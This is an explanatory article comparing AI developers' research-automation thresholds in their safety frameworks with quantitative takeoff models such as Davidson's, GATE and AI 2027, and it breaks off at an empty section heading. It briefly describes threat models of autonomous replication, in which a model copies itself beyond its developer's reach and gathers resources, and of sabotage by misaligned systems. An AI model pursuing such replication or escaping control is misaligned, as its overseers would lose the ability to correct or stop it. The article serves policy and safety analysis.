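# AI research automation thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, compared with takeoff models

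## Safety frameworks and takeoff models

An AI research automation threshold is a level of AI capability, defined in a developer's safety policy, at which AI systems contribute so much to building better AI systems that the policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (the maker of Gemini) have each defined one. Forecasters study the same prospect using takeoff models, which are quantitative models of how fast AI improves once AI does a growing share of the work of improving it. These models estimate how much of the research AI can take over and how much sooner the next advance arrives as a result, whereas the policies specify which capabilities require which safeguards.

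A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capability levels to safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI later said it wrote the framework to guide how it spots capability progress and plans its response. The current edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the parts such a policy needs. The developer identifies capability levels at which a model without extra protection could pose severe risk, sets up procedures to detect when a model reaches them, and prepares the protections in advance. Outside parties help where the law requires it or the developer thinks it appropriate.

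Anthropic still describes its policy as voluntary, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that developers' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI handle legal compliance in documents separate from their frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework covers internal practices beyond what the law currently requires.

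The frameworks change often, so any statement about them needs a date. Anthropic's framework reached its ninth version, numbered 3.4, in July 2026. OpenAI published a major revision of its framework in April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it again in August 2026.

### What a capability threshold does

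A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a safety framework requires stated safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic power. For such a model, Anthropic commits to filtering conversations, controlling which trusted users are exempt, continuing to test whether users can get round the filters, and guarding the model against theft.

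Google sets its thresholds by mapping the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. OpenAI first decides which risks warrant a threshold. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

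OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a system that reaches its High level, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. The distinction matters for automated research because a developer can use an AI researcher internally without ever releasing it. Safeguards on only the public product would not cover most of that system's work.

Developers also need warning before a model reaches a threshold, because protections take time to build. Google therefore sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to signal that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff examine how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response.

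Developers use a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation, for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The scale rises from SL1, which is enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Google ties its recommended security levels to the goals in RAND's scale, and Anthropic refers to the scale in its recommendations to the industry.

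Anthropic has changed how firmly its thresholds bind it. Under its first policy, as GovAI recounts, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

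### How AI research became a threshold

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a different trigger for AI systems that act on their own. The trigger was autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, obtain the money or computing power to keep running, and adjust to obstacles without human help.

In October 2024, with version 2.0, Anthropic turned that trigger into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would no longer automatically require the higher standard of protection. Instead, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards. According to the changelog, Anthropic had chosen replication partly to have some threshold while it developed a better sense of the threats, and had since concluded that replication ability, at the levels it first considered, did not warrant the higher standard.

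The same revision added a threshold for AI systems that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic justified it by saying that such systems could bring rapid and unpredictable advances, faster than the company could evaluate and address the risks. It also said they might be an early sign that AI was about to automate research in other fields.

This changed the kind of danger the policy addresses. With replication, the danger is that the model itself runs somewhere its developer cannot reach. A model that is good at AI research might be harmless in every other respect and still speed up the development of a dangerous successor, and it would also speed up the development of every other capability in the framework. In the current text, Anthropic warns that AI research alone could accelerate progress until all the other threats it lists develop very quickly, including novel biological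 weapons and sabotage by misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend).

OpenAI reached a similar ranking by April 2025. It made AI self-improvement one of three tracked categories, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. It put autonomous replication among its research categories, which are for possible dangers that do not yet meet its five conditions for tracking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks self-improvement because it could create new challenges for human control of AI systems. Google reasons that, without proper management, models with strong research ability may reduce society's overall capacity to manage AI risks, whether from misuse, misalignment or wider disruption.

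The main weakness of research automation thresholds has been that they are hard to measure. Evaluators can stage a replication attempt in a closed test environment and watch whether the model succeeds, but faster research shows up across a whole company, mixed with the effects of more staff and more chips. Since adding its research threshold, Anthropic has reworked it four times, in March 2025 and in February, April and July 2026. In the July changelog, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and says it is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

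### The research loop and takeoff models

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research. In practice, a model writes code for experiments and helps interpret the results, so researchers can try more ideas each month. Some of these ideas make training more efficient. The developer uses them to train a more capable model at the same cost, then uses that model in the next round of research.

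The loop will accelerate only if each round helps the next enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Experiments also need chips, which better software does not supply, and people still take part at every stage. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, though they might be able to in the near future.

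A developer can intervene in the loop by delaying its use of a new model to build the next one, as Amodei proposes. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

Takeoff models use equations to describe the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. "Takeoff speed" means the calendar time between two levels of AI capability, but authors choose different levels. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, while Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Two forecasts of a "three-year takeoff" may therefore refer to different periods.

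Such models also leave out most of what the frameworks cover. Davidson acknowledges that his model can give a date for AI that automates 30% of research and development, but not for AI that surpasses people at deception or AI that would destroy humanity if its goals were wrong. These models can estimate how much time passes between two levels of automation, but not what becomes dangerous in that time. The frameworks describe those dangers but contain no dates.

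### Effective compute

The two literatures do share a unit. Effective compute is training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model) multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute puts hardware and software on one scale. If a new training method reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, each operation counts as ten under the old method. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software.

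In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use 3 times as much compute and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, with compute and algorithmic efficiency each contributing half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one. Because growth compounds, effective compute would then grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

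Developers have used this unit to schedule their own safety work. Anthropic's October 2024 framework required comprehensive testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. At the footnote's illustrative baseline of 9 times a year, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. At double that rate it takes less than four months, which gives testers half as long to do the same work.

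Effective compute has limits that affect any calculation based on it. It counts every algorithmic advance as a reduction in the compute needed, even when the advance lets a model do something new. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to build human-level AI with 2020 methods, and notes that he leaves out training data and environments as inputs. Anthropic uses effective compute only to illustrate its threshold, which concerns the overall capabilities of AI systems.

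### Why the terms need converting

Developers phrase their research thresholds in one of two ways. A model crosses a replacement threshold when it can do the work of a stated group of researchers. A developer crosses an acceleration threshold when AI progress has sped up by a stated amount, such as a doubling. Takeoff modellers instead start with the automation fraction, the share of research tasks that AI could do in place of people. From it they derive multipliers for how much more effective the research staff becomes, how much faster algorithms improve, and how much faster AI improves in total.

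Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described the threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress. Researchers who get through twice as much work still wait for the same chips to finish their experiments, so their algorithms may improve at much less than twice the old speed. Algorithms are also only one of the two factors in effective compute. A company where AI had doubled researchers' output could therefore still be well short of Anthropic's threshold.

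On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing to the American securities regulator that it had met its AI research automation threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the passage. Five days earlier, the non-profit evaluator METR had said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models were plausibly already past the threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. A threshold that a developer crosses while the risk is still low works as an early warning, provided that the developer notices promptly and has enough time left to act.

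In an earlier version of the same filing, Anthropic warned that AI-assisted research could speed up model development faster than the company can develop, test and apply its safety measures, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also admitted there that it has not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed an industry-wide principle that progress beyond each successive capability threshold should require a demonstration that sufficient safeguards are in place. Whether any developer can satisfy that principle depends on how long safeguards take to build once it recognises the threshold, and on how quickly research advances in the meantime. Judging whether safeguards will be in place before the danger arrives therefore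 requires both the thresholds and the takeoff models.

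## The share of research that AI can do

The automation fraction, f, is the share of the work that AI could take over. If f is 20%, people would have to do the other 80%. Davidson built his 2023 Full Takeoff Model around this fraction. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the research institute Epoch AI, lets readers run the model themselves, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adapts several parts of Davidson's model.

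### From training compute to automated tasks

Davidson starts with all the cognitive tasks in the world economy, meaning any work that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. This includes office work and the thinking involved in manual jobs. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. He says AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to use AI for it, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

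He measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of these tasks. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so AI could then add about $10 trillion a year. He acknowledges that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

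Davidson defines the effective FLOP gap as the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all the tasks, divided by the amount needed for AI that can do 20% of them. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) His best guess is 10,000. In his central scenario, which assumes 2020 algorithms, training takes 10^32 FLOP for AI that can do 20% of the tasks and 10^36 FLOP for AI that can do all of them.

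The evidence for that ratio is weak and conflicting. GPT models looked likely to need about 10,000 times more compute to solve some benchmarks than others. Tasks in the economy vary more than benchmarks do, which suggests an even larger gap. Brain size suggests a smaller one. Among people, a brain 10% larger is associated with about 5 more IQ points. Davidson extrapolates that a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap, though he admits the extrapolation is heroic. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, so this reasoning gives a gap of about 100. He considers anything from 10 to 100,000,000 plausible.

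The model interpolates between 20% and 100%. For example, a straight line on a logarithmic scale would spread the remaining 80 percentage points over four tenfold increases in effective compute, adding 20 points with each increase. AI could then do 40% of tasks at 10^33 operations, 60% at 10^34 and 80% at 10^35.

How long the crossing takes depends on how fast effective compute grows. In a simplified calculation without any help from AI, Davidson assumes it grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude take eight years. The full model simulates this growth instead of assuming a constant rate. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes its core as three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and which tasks AI can do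 at that level. It then combines AI's labour with people's to calculate how far hardware, software and spending advance before the next step. Investment speeds up once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, which is when Davidson expects investors and others to "wake up" to its potential.

With his best-guess inputs, going from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years if only people do the research and about 5 years if AI contributes. He then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges, and the median time was 2.9 years. Among runs that reached full automation by 2100, a tenth took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. The median is shorter than 5 years partly because the typical gap in these runs was nearer 2,000 than 10,000, and partly because in some runs AI research was easier to automate than other work. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 3.6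 years for the version it documents. The familiar "three years" is therefore the middle of a wide distribution and changes with the inputs.

Several of those inputs are now out of date. Davidson assumed that the algorithms for training human-level AI would double in efficiency every 2.5 years, which he called conservative. *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed for a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. Davidson also expected the effective compute of the largest training run to grow about fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold a year later, without counting any help from AI. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the model, estimates that it actually grew about tenfold a year over the preceding decade. Davidson says faster algorithmic progress would make full automation come sooner and shorten takeoff.

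Davidson's assumption about the starting level of automation is also out of date. He drew new inputs for any simulation that implied AI could already readily automate more than 5% of research and development. That was reasonable in 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold. His requirement of 10^36 operations for full automation was high by some forecasters' standards even in 2023. When he lowered the median requirement to about 10^31, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

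### Which tasks, and how to weight them

The 2.9-year median is for AI going from 20% to 100% of tasks in the whole economy. AI research is a small part of that economy and probably one of the easier parts to automate. Davidson assumes slightly lower training requirements for research, so AI that could do 20% of the economy's tasks might already be able to do 40% of those in hardware and software research. The median from 20% to 100% of research tasks is longer, at 4.3 years, because that period starts earlier, when progress is slower and AI has not yet done much to speed up its own development. The longer figure is more relevant to safety frameworks, which concern research inside AI companies.

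Both figures describe what AI could do. Davidson also distinguishes performing a task from automating it, which requires enough chips to run the copies of the AI needed to replace everyone now doing the work. Even with enough chips, a company might keep a capable model out of its own research for safety reasons, so f would be high while actual use stayed low. Usage figures can also overstate f. If AI drafts most of a company's code but engineers spend their days checking and correcting it, the company has not automated most of its programming.

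The share also depends on how tasks are weighted. The table below describes a hypothetical research team that works 100 hours a week. Value here means each task's share of the team's pay.

| Task | Hours | Share of value | Could AI do it? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Writing experiment code | 14 | 7% | Yes |
| Fixing routine bugs | 8 | 4% | Yes |
| Writing software tests | 6 | 3% | Yes |
| Cleaning data | 6 | 3% | Yes |
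| Summarising papers | 3 | 2% | Yes |
| Plotting results | 3 | 1% | Yes |
| Diagnosing failed training runs | 20 | 22% | No |
| Designing experiments | 16 | 20% | No |
| Judging which results to trust | 12 | 18% | No |
| Choosing what to study next | 12 | 20% | No |

AI can do six of the ten tasks, so f is 60% by count. Those tasks take 40 of the 100 hours, so f is 40% by hours, and they account for 20% of the team's pay, so f is 20% by value. The count is the least reliable measure because anyone can raise it by splitting an easy task in two. Hours measure how much time AI would free. Value allows for the possibility that an hour saved on cleaning data is worth less than an hour spent choosing what to study.

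The result also depends on which year's prices set the weights. When AI makes a task cheap, the task's share of total spending tends to fall. If prices were constantly updated, a task would count for less just as AI took it over, and f could stay low while AI did more and more. Davidson avoids this by fixing the weights at their 2020 values.

### How much labour automation adds

Suppose every experiment needs each task done in full, so extra work on one task cannot make up for missing work on another. Before AI, a team takes one week per experiment. AI then takes over a fraction f of the work, quickly and cheaply, but people still spend 1 − f of a week on each experiment. If they move all their time to the remaining tasks, they can complete 1/(1 − f) experiments a week. The labour multiplier, which is the team's effective research labour with AI divided by its effective research labour without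 it, therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however many copies of the AI the team runs.

If AI automates half the work, the team can gain at most 2x. For the hypothetical team, the limit is 1.67x if f is measured by hours and 1.25x if it is measured by value. Measuring f by the number of tasks would give a misleading 2.5x. The team will gain less than the limit if someone has to check the AI's work, or if the people who used to clean data cannot design experiments.

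In practice, tasks can replace one another to some extent. A team with unlimited programming help can run fifty versions of an experiment where it once had to choose one carefully, so cheap coding makes up for some scarce judgement. Economists represent this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, in which a single number, ρ, determines how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Davidson and *GATE* both set ρ below zero. At such values extra work on an automated task helps, but the tasks left to people still hold back the total. If AI supplies unlimited labour on its tasks and people divide their time equally among the rest, the result is:

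labour multiplier = 1/(1 − f)^(1 + 1/|ρ|)

The 1 in the exponent comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks, and the 1/|ρ| comes from the abundance of AI labour on the others. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, 1/|ρ| approaches zero and the strict limit applies again. At Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5, the exponent is 3. The middle column of the next table uses an illustrative value of ρ = −2.

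| Automation fraction (f) | No substitution: 1/(1 − f) | ρ = −2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.4x | 1.95x |
| 50% | 2x | 2.8x | 8x |
| 80% | 5x | 11x | 125x |
| 90% | 10x | 32x | 1,000x |
| 99% | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |

Davidson treats 1/(1 − f) as the minimum gain, whereas in the strict case it is the maximum. He reasons that AI would not have automated a task unless it at least matched the people who used to do it, and that any further AI labour adds to the total. By his figures, automating half the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8. How much the gain exceeds the minimum depends on how much AI labour the developer can run and on ρ, for which he found only weakly relevant evidence.

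The largest numbers in the table are calculated for unlimited AI labour with no other constraint, so they are not forecasts. Davidson also includes inputs that neither people nor AI can replace, which are computing power for experiments in software research and physical equipment in hardware research. His "wild guess" is that even full automation with unlimited AI would make hardware progress only about 100 times faster if the equipment stayed the same.

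This uncertainty about ρ matters for any threshold expressed as a multiple. To double its research labour, a developer needs f to reach 50% if tasks cannot replace one another, but only about 21% if ρ is −0.5 and AI labour is plentiful. Near full automation, small errors in measuring f greatly change the estimated multiple, even under the strict limit. A team that measures f as 90% when it is really 95% will calculate a limit of 10x instead of 20x.

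### Criticisms and replies

The most serious objection is to the effective FLOP gap. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report argues that much of the evidence sets a minimum for the gap and that Davidson wrongly averages these minimums into a central estimate. AI passed the whole human range in some games before it could do other work at all, so studying skill within one field reveals little about the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks. The reviewer would rely more on comparisons between fields, which suggest a gap of at least four orders of magnitude among language tasks, and possibly more than eight once the comparison includes tasks that AI must learn by trial and error.

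Davidson's range extends to eight orders of magnitude, and he gives reasons against going much higher. He doubted that a model with 300 times the compute of the best AI of the time could do 20% of cognitive tasks. If he was right, and full automation takes 10^36 operations, the gap is no more than nine orders of magnitude. However, his doubts about a gap much above five rest on brain size, and the reviewer is right that this evidence gives only a minimum. A larger gap would make takeoff slower. It would also make full automation arrive sooner if the compute required for it stayed the same, because AI would start helping with research at a lower level of compute.

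The reviewer also questions the formula for effective compute, which multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency. This implies that a better algorithm brings the same proportional gain at every scale. But Droppo and Elibol compared two types of acoustic model, which process recorded speech, and found that the transformer gained more from each increase in compute than the older LSTM. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* extends that pattern from 10^24 to 10^36 operations, a long extrapolation from one pair of speech models, and concludes that simple multiplication would understate the improvement by a factor of about 150.

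A smooth curve also cannot represent sudden advances. The reviewer would not be shocked if some new prompting method or design took AI to full automation within a few years. Davidson puts the chance of a large jump around the human level at about 6%. Partly because of this possibility, his personal probability for a takeoff of under a year is about ten percentage points higher than the one from his simulations.

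Readers have also objected that measuring takeoff from 20% makes the result depend on the choice of starting point. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* address this by reporting how long software efficiency takes to double at various times before full automation. The median doubling time is 2.4 years at five years before full automation, 1.2 years at two years before, and 0.2 years (about ten weeks) at one year before. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, whatever starting percentage is used.

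Those short doubling times make delays more important. In the simulation, developers use each new AI system immediately, and Davidson allows for practical difficulties partly by choosing a smaller gap. The reviewer says this shifts the forecast in the right direction but may misrepresent how events unfold, because runaway growth can occur only if the time between inventing something and using it keeps shrinking. Davidson replies that he expects short delays in AI research, which has no outside customers to reassure and faces less regulation. He still lengthens his personal estimates by about 30% to cover delays and other work that the model omits. A deliberate wait such as Anthropic's 14 days would be about 1% of a three-year takeoff but a fifth of a ten-week doubling.

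It is also unclear whether AI will automate its own research early or late. It may do so early because computers can often check code automatically, benchmarks give research a measurable target, and the work needs no robots. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* counters that research demands deep understanding and creativity. The model overestimates the length of takeoff if AI automates research tasks early and underestimates it if AI automates them late. Davidson assumes that AI will automate them somewhat early.

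The reviewer's request for validation remains the hardest to satisfy. The reviewer suggests starting the model in 2012 to see whether it reproduces the following decade, and repeating the analysis with the economic weights of 2000 or 2010. The reviewer concedes that even a good match would be weak evidence, because the inputs were probably chosen with knowledge of that decade. The three-year median is best read as the result of a set of stated assumptions, some of which are already out of date.

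### What GATE does differently

*GATE* also links the share of tasks that AI can do to effective compute, with the share rising linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Users choose the amount needed for full automation and the size of the gap below it. The modellers set the starting share so that predicted spending on compute matches the actual share of world output that goes to computing.

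*GATE* differs from Davidson's model mainly in how investment is set. Davidson fixes growth rates for spending and switches to higher ones after the "wake-up". In *GATE*, an imaginary planner divides the economy's output each year between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, aiming to maximise the value of consumption over time. The modelled cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the pace of investment, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. In the model, existing chips also lose about 30% of their capacity a year, and hardware and software efficiency have upper limits.

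*GATE* also lets extra running compute make up for a smaller training run. In the modellers' example, the largest training run uses 10^30 operations, and allowing the trained model up to 100 times its usual running compute lets it do tasks that would otherwise need a run of 10^31. The reviewer had asked for this trade-off in the earlier model, and Davidson found that including it brought full automation forward by about five years in his best-guess scenario.

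The labour multiplier also depends on whether people move to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. In *GATE*, they move at once by default, as in the formula above, but users can also choose the opposite extreme, in which they never move. Without this movement, automating half the tasks with ρ at −0.5 and unlimited AI labour multiplies effective labour by 4 instead of 8. If tasks also cannot replace one another at all, automating half of them adds nothing, because the people on the remaining tasks get no help. Neither extreme describes an AI company well, but its engineers can probably change tasks more easily than most workers can.

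*GATE* shares some gaps with Davidson's older model. It leaves out training data as a separate input, and it assumes a fixed list of tasks although automation may create new ones. Unlike Davidson's model, it has no separate automation fraction for AI research. Hardware and software progress depends on total research spending, with no distinction between human and AI labour, so automation speeds up research by making the economy richer and AI a better investment. *GATE* is therefore the better guide to how fast an economy could pay for automation, but of the two, only Davidson's model can relate the share of research AI could do to the labour a developer gains.

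## From faster research work to faster AI progress

A gain in research labour leads to faster AI progress through several steps, and it usually shrinks at each one. Published estimates of how much AI accelerates AI research refer to different steps, so they are easy to misread. For example, a 5x gain in research labour could mean less than a 2x gain in overall progress.

### The four speedups

Four measures connect faster work on a single task to faster AI progress. The first is the speedup on that task, which is 10x for an engineer who finishes a piece of code in one hour instead of ten. The labour multiplier is the speedup across all the research staff's work, and it is usually much smaller because AI helps less with other tasks. The software multiplier is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI labour than without it. The overall multiplier, m, is how many times faster AI improves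 when both algorithms and compute are counted.

To get from labour to software, suppose that a developer's algorithmic progress each month depends on its research labour, L, and the compute it has for experiments, E:

software progress = k × L^a × E^b

The exponents a and b show how strongly progress responds to labour and to compute, and k stands for everything else. If AI raises L while E stays fixed, k and E^b are the same with and without AI. Dividing the rate with AI by the rate without it therefore cancels them and leaves:

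software multiplier = (labour multiplier)^a

If a were 1, doubling the labour would double progress. At a = 0.5, doubling progress takes four times the labour, because extra researchers increasingly compete for the same chips.

Nobody has a good measurement of a. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, estimate that researchers at leading companies would advance 40% as fast with a tenth of the compute. That implies b is about 0.4. If doubling both staff and chips would double the pace of research, a is about 0.6. The 40% is partly a guess. Six AI safety researchers gave a median of 60% in an informal poll, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it because they thought frontier research depended more on compute. At 60%, a would be nearly 0.8.

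The step from software to overall progress uses effective compute, in which the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency add up on a logarithmic scale. Let c be the share of normal progress that comes from compute growth, and suppose AI does not change that growth. The remaining share, 1 − c, speeds up by the software multiplier, s:

m = c + (1 − c) × s

Solving for s gives the software multiplier that a given overall multiplier requires:

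s = (m − c)/(1 − c)

Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to training compute, and a simulation by the research group Forethought also assumes an even split. With c at 0.5, making overall progress 1.5 times as fast requires software to improve twice as fast. If compute accounted for 70% of normal progress, software would have to improve 2.7 times as fast for the same overall gain. The formula would understate m if AI also sped up compute growth, for instance by earning money that the developer spends on chips.

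### One laboratory, four numbers

Suppose coding takes up half of a laboratory's research time, and AI lets its engineers write code ten times faster. Coding then takes 5% of the original total and the other work still takes 50%, so the same research takes 55% as long as before.

| Speedup | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Speed on coding | Assumed | 10x |
| Labour multiplier | 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) | 1.82x |
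| Software multiplier, with a = 0.6 | 1.82^0.6 | 1.43x |
| Overall multiplier, with c = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.43 | 1.22x |

The laboratory would gain more from AI that helps with more kinds of work than from a faster coding tool. Raising the coding speedup from 10x to 100x would increase the overall multiplier only from 1.22x to 1.25x, because the labour multiplier is already close to 2x, its limit when half the work is automated (1/(1 − f), with f = 0.5). Extending the 10x speedup to 80% of the work would increase the overall multiplier to 1.57x.

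The labour multiplier would be higher if extra coding could partly make up for scarce judgement. The last two steps would still shrink the gain whenever *a* is below 1 and part of normal progress comes from compute.

### The AI 2027 milestones

The AI 2027 forecast assumes that a leading company has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland define this as AI that does coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The company must also be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets the same standard for the whole research job, including choosing experiments.

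The "superintelligent AI researcher" is more capable still. Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. At every cognitive task, "artificial superintelligence" is ahead of the best professionals by twice their lead over the median professional.

The forecasters give each milestone an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5 means that one week of algorithmic progress with AI equals five weeks without it. Both cases exclude significant growth in compute, so this is the software multiplier. In the next table, the overall multipliers come from the formula above with c = 0.5, and the other figures are the forecasters' medians.

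| Milestone | Software multiplier | Overall multiplier | Time to next milestone with people only | Time to next milestone with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 3x | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 13x | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | about 125x | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x | about 1,000x | – | – |

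The 4 years apply only if the superhuman coder is not already a superhuman AI researcher, a possibility to which the forecasters give 15%.

### How the forecasters chose the numbers

Kokotajlo and Lifland get their 5x estimate for the superhuman coder by first assuming that coding becomes about 100 times faster. Research as a whole speeds up far less, because people still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. They then estimate what a company could do if coding took almost no time.

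The largest gain comes from moving chips between teams. A company normally splits its chips among several teams, partly because each team's experiments pause while its engineers write code. If coding takes almost no time, the most important project can use all the chips without leaving them idle. The forecasters estimate a gain of 1.5x to 3x from this. They expect another 1.2x to 2x from running smaller experiments, 1.2x to 2x from catching bugs and stopping failed runs early, and 1.1x to 1.5x from more elaborate experiments. They allow for a loss of up to 20% because copies of one AI share blind spots. Multiplying these ranges gives 5.8x, which they round down to 5x.

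The same approach produced 417x for the superhuman AI researcher, which the forecasters rejected as too high. They relied on two other methods instead. One begins by making every researcher 30 times faster on the same chips. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, which they estimate cuts the gain from 30x to about 7x. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the gain by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. The forecasters roughly halve the product to allow for shared blind spots, which leaves 26x. By these estimates, extra speed helps much more than extra headcount, with the exponent a at about 0.57 for speed and only 0.32 for the number of researchers.

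The other method uses interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked how fast AI progress would be if every employee had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, and the answers averaged about 5x. That is an overall multiplier, so the forecasters doubled it to get a software multiplier, then multiplied by 2.5 for the higher quality of the researchers to get 24x. The exact formula turns 5x into 9x rather than 10x, but this difference is trivial compared with the range of answers, from 1.5x to 20x. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews of this kind, in which researchers estimated how much sooner three, ten or 30 years' worth of progress would arrive.

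The figure of 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times faster than one staffed by median researchers. For research judgement alone, without engineering skill, the difference was 3.25x. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best person, which multiplies the 25x by 3.25 squared, or about 10, to give 250x. The forecasters then estimated a further gain of 8x for artificial superintelligence.

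The 5x is probably the most useful of these numbers, since it describes a stage at which people still choose the experiments. But it comes from multiplying a list of separate gains, as the rejected 417x does, which casts doubt on it. This method seems to exaggerate, because the five interviewees' estimates for separate gains multiplied to 14x, while their direct answers averaged 5x. The larger multipliers assume that the differences between good and excellent researchers continue far beyond any human researcher.

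### From multipliers to months

The forecasters first estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next. For the 19-year estimate, they assumed that the world had accumulated about 10 years' worth of research when AI matched the median company researcher, and that matching the best researcher took another 5 years, increasing the total by half. The next gap is twice as large, so it requires two such increases, which multiply the total by 1.5² = 2.25. Going from 15 years' worth of research to 33.75 takes about 19 more years. If matching the best researcher took 10 years instead of 5, the next gap would take 60.

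AI then shortens these periods by a multiplier that rises along the way. Between the superhuman and superintelligent AI researchers it goes from 25x to 250x. If it rises exponentially with progress across the gap, the calendar time is:

19 × (1/25 − 1/250)/ln 10 ≈ 0.3 years

This matches the forecasters' median. The three median periods add up to about nine months, which would take the company from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December 2027, the date in the scenario. The forecasters' own median for superintelligence is later, April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The project also consulted professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who expected somewhat longer gaps of 0.55 years from the coder to the superhuman researcher and a year from there to the superintelligent one.

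### What the AI Futures Model changed

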